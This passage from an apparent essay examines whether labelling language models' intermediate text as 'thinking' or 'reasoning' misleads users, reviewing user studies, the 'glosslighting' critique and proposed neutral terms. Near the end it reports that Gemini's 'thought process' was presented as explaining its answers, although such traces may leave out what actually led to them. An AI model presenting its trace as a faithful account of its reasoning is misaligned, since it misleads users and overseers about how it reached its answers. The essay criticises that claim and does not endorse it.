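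The caring statements raised ratings of the chatbot's warmth from 4.0 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, and of its empathy from 46 to 56 out of 100. The expert statements raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 62 to 72. These effects were modest, at roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Ratings of competence and the wish to use the chatbot again did not differ significantly between the groups.

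Some participants said that the pause to think made the conversation feel "more real and human", while others found the display fake or patronizing. At the end, the researchers asked whether participants believed that chatbots have feelings and intelligence, and the answers did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers asked this mainly to check that the groups were comparable, and people rarely change such beliefs in ten minutes, so the result is only weak evidence that displays of thinking do not make people more likely to believe in a machine mind.

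Neither experiment isolates the effect of the word "thinking". In the chatbot study, the groups that saw the word also had more to read and waited longer, and in the exam study people saw different texts, not the same text under different names. Cox and colleagues mention earlier research that comes closer. Khadpe and colleagues described the same conversational agent with metaphors that implied different levels of competence, which substantially changed how people rated it and whether they wanted to adopt it. Xu and colleagues found that people rated a social chatbot more highly if they first read an explanation of it than if they read none, whether the explanation presented it as an intelligent entity or as a machine. So descriptions can affect how people rate a chatbot, but a mechanical description doesn't necessarily lower their ratings.

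*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varied both the correctness and the tone of the traces that accompanied a model's moral judgements, to separate their effects. Researchers could adapt this design to test the vocabulary directly by showing everyone the same trace, labelled "thinking" for one group and "intermediate text" for another, and comparing how many wrong answers each group accepts. Without such tests, claims about how the word "thinking" affects users go well beyond the evidence.

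### Defined narrowly, heard broadly

LaCroix and colleagues object to how people use a word's technical and everyday meanings together. Most words have several related meanings, which linguists call polysemy, and this usually does no harm. They call polysemy "strategic" when speakers can benefit from a broad meaning and retreat to a narrow one if someone objects. A company can announce that its model thinks and, if challenged, reply that it only means the model writes text before answering. LaCroix and colleagues call this practice "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight".

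LaCroix and colleagues' example from this field is Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting. Its title says that prompting "elicits reasoning", but its text puts the word in quotation marks and leaves open whether the model is reasoning. Readers who see only the titles and headlines miss that caveat. Later technical reports, including those for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, describe improved "reasoning capabilities", which, according to LaCroix and colleagues, means better scores on standard benchmarks.

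LaCroix and colleagues call a use strategic if its misleading effect is foreseeable and institutions reward it, even when the speaker sincerely intends the narrow meaning. They don't think quotation marks or a footnote are enough to excuse it. This definition makes the charge easier to prove, because nobody has to establish Wei and colleagues' motives, but also very broad. LaCroix and colleagues' list of suspect terms includes "agent", "alignment" and even "language model".

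They show convincingly that researchers and companies use these words in two senses, but not how people outside the field understand them. They treat the broad reading as virtually certain without measuring what readers conclude from a title such as Wei and colleagues'. They cite research by Tully and colleagues, who found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it and suggested that companies might benefit from marketing to them. That gives companies a reason to keep AI mysterious, but it doesn't show that words like "thinking" make it mysterious.

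LaCroix and colleagues accept that metaphors can help science. Psychologists' work on reward and learning inspired computer algorithms, which later helped neuroscientists explain what certain dopamine-producing brain cells do. But LaCroix and colleagues think the audience for such metaphors has changed. Until the 1990s, people who used them about AI mostly talked to other specialists, who knew the metaphors' limits. Today's product names reach millions of people who don't know those limits.

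People who reject an established term are also easily misunderstood. Someone who says that language models don't "hallucinate" will seem to be claiming that the models never make things up, when the point may be that they have no experiences. Similarly, "this model doesn't think" can now be a remark about the model's settings, so a sceptic who means it as a claim about minds has to say so.

### Horsepower and other defences

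The Quanta Magazine essay calls the field's terms wishful, but its writer intends to keep using them. He compares "reasoning" to "horsepower", which nobody takes to mean that an engine contains horses. Scientists often borrow a familiar word for something they don't yet understand, and the word's original meaning can fade with use.

The comparison shows that a word can take on a meaning separate from its origin. But "horsepower" is a unit with an exact definition, so engineers can measure it, while "thinking" has no agreed measure. Everyone can also see that a car isn't a horse, but people who use a thinking model can't see which parts of the ordinary meaning of "thinking" still apply. They may reasonably wonder whether the model understood the question, considered alternatives or meant what it wrote.

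"Reasoning" is easier to defend, because it can be defined purely by function. The Quanta Magazine essay describes it as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. That description doesn't require a mind, so a program that proves theorems could fit it. Researchers can then test how well a particular model fits. Tal Linzen, who works at New York University and Google, told the magazine that what matters is whether a system can apply an algorithm reliably, regardless of whether anyone calls that reasoning.

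*On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces*, a blog post responding to the 2025 version of the position paper, agrees with most of it but adds that arguments about such words are futile without clear definitions. The post uses "thinking" for both quick intuition and slow deliberation, and "reasoning" only for structured inference. By those definitions, the "thinking" switch is mislabeled. A model with the switch off still gives quick answers, which would count as thinking if a person gave them from intuition. Turning it on adds something closer to an attempt at reasoning. The post also recommends studying models as experimental psychologists study people, by testing what they do instead of relying on their descriptions of how they do it, and researchers can do this whatever they call the text.

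Replacing the old words doesn't guarantee neutrality either. A derivation is a series of steps from which a result follows, so "derivational trace" suggests the connection between steps and answer that Kambhampati and colleagues doubt. Their project page rejects "chain of thought" on the grounds that the mechanism is token prediction and not logical inference. That argument assumes the mechanism can't be both. The paper also uses human metaphors. It says that R1 will "babble" for pages and calls the traces "mumblings", words for people who talk without making sense. "Intermediate tokens" is the most neutral of the proposed terms, but it covers both a row of dots and a valid proof, so distinguishing them requires other words.

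Changing the term also doesn't correct a false claim. Google told Gemini's users that its "thought process" shows why it responded as it did. Replacing "thought process" with "intermediate tokens" would have made the claim sound more technical but no better supported. A more accurate notice could keep the word "thinking": "This is text the model wrote while thinking. It may leave out what led to the answer."
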